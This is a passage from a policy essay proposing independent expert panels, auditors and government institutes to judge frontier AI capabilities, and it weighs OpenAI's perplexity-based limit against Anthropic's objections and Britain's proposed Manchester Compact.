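The model under review does not itself improve in those three weeks, although people may find better ways to use it. The problem is the next model. A verdict of "not reached" is reassuring only until the developer's newest system catches up with the cut-off. If the threshold depends on task length and the trend holds, the time left is

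110 days × log₂(cut-off ÷ latest result).

If a model manages half the required length, the panel has 110 days. If it manages 80%, the panel has only about 35 days, and a three-week review would use 21 of them. The verdict therefore needs an expiry date.

A three-week review will soon be too short to time skilled people on new test tasks that are hard enough for the best models. Someone who works eight hours a day can put in about 120 hours during a review. On the current trend, the best public models will handle tasks of that length by about July 2027. After that, someone would have to build up a stock of harder, already timed tasks before a review begins.

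A short review also doesn't suit every question. METR's study of Anthropic took about three times as many hours as a famine review, and its estimates still varied widely. For the AI-research threshold, a panel would do better to rely on evaluators who stay inside the company all year, and to meet only when those evaluators and the developer disagree.

### Judging before anyone is hurt

The famine committee can, at least in principle, check its reasoning against deaths. An AI panel should reach its verdict before anyone is harmed, and if the safeguards then work, there may never be any victims. That makes it hard to know whether the panel judges accurately.

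The organisers could test the panel on a past case by giving it only the evidence that existed when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, asking for a verdict within three weeks, and comparing that verdict with what Epoch AI and others worked out later. Ten such exercises on older models would show whether the panel tends to overstate or understate capabilities. Members would remember some of what happened, so the organisers should remove names and dates and include a few obscure models.

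The panel would also have to weigh the harm that caution can do. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to the people who repair them, and delaying its release leaves those flaws in place for longer. But The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as finding "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. If safeguards might fail, it is more important to know what a model can do without them.

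### Auditors and government institutes

A government could also bring in outsiders by licensing auditors to inspect AI companies, much as accountants inspect their books. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). OpenAI's policy proposals of April 2026 had already included auditing and incident reporting. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought some of these ideas were good but also pointed to lobbying led by OpenAI executives.

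Auditors would be better than a panel at routine work. They have permanent staff, can return every quarter, and can notice when a company runs ten tests but reports only eight. There is plenty of this work to do, since seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero for involving even an internal audit team.

Auditors' usual weakness is that the client chooses and pays them. A regulator could remove most of this weakness by assigning auditors to companies and rotating them. Even then, an auditor is best at checking whether the numbers are right and whether the company kept its promises. Several experts from different fields are more likely than one firm to judge correctly whether 4 successes in 12 amount to a dangerous capability. Auditors could work with these experts by joining the preparation team.

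Government institutes are stronger candidates for the whole job. They can hold secret evidence, which matters most for biological weapons, and a parliament can give them the power to demand access. They also have money. The latest British budget added £500 million to a package that includes testing frontier AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

A country that could fund only one body should probably choose an institute with legal powers rather than a panel without them. But an institute answers to a government with its own interest in the result, so other governments may not believe its findings. Few people in Beijing would trust an American institute's finding that a Chinese model was dangerous, and few in Washington would trust a Chinese institute's finding about an American model. A panel with members from several countries would be more likely to be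 believed, and it could also review the institute's findings when a developer disputed them.

### The argument over a yardstick

In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed using a single number, which would be simpler than any of these bodies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

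Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although they give competitors a clearer idea of the company's progress. Under the plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

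Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the exchange and publishing Anthropic's loss curve in return. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, for three reasons. Loss misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems. It is also easy to game, and capping it would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

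Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much progress a cap would miss. Among models that anyone can download and that have the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once companies could improve their models only in ways the cap misses. They would probably then work harder on those improvements, and the cap would slow them even less.

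Kaplan has the stronger argument about limits. A model's loss gives little indication of whether the model can help someone make a weapon, and two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. But OpenAI's proposal has an advantage over capability thresholds, because a company can measure loss cheaply and early, before the later training begins. Mowshowitz, in the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), called it a good candidate for one measure among several.

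That suggests using loss to trigger a review. Any model whose loss fell below an agreed level would go to the panel automatically, even if nobody had asked for a review. To make gaming harder, a government institute could measure the loss on text that it kept secret.

OpenAI's plan would need something like a panel anyway. Perplexity can show that a model has reached a limit, but people still have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the model to go beyond it. OpenAI has not proposed who should do this.

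The exchange also suggests that a panel could get access to sensitive data. Within two weeks, two rivals published figures that companies rarely share. Anthropic did so only a month after redacting most of METR's best evidence. Companies seem more willing to reveal sensitive numbers when a competitor does the same, so a panel should ask all of them for the same data at the same time.

### The Manchester Compact

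On 30 November 2026, the day of Altman and Brockman's post, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". Britain wants to agree it during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
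- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The AI Security Institute was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's help to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations.

The third aim is close to the idea of a panel, but Burnham's announcement does not name the experts, give them a right to see anything, or attach a consequence to what they find. British law will not settle these matters soon either. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants the international agreement before its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

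Governments could make the aim much more useful by agreeing that someone other than the developer can start a review, that reviewers see raw results, and that refusing access delays the release. Each country could then enforce these rules through its own laws. But the G20 works by consensus, so a single large country could remove any of them, and a statement of principles is more likely.

The IPC started with a shared scale in one country and added the Famine Review Committee ten years later. AI is moving too fast for such a wait, but governments could also start small. Britain and a few willing partners could set cut-offs for cyber attack alone, the area with the best tests, and have a panel review models from developers that agree to take part. The first few verdicts would expose faults in the cut-offs while they were still easy to change.
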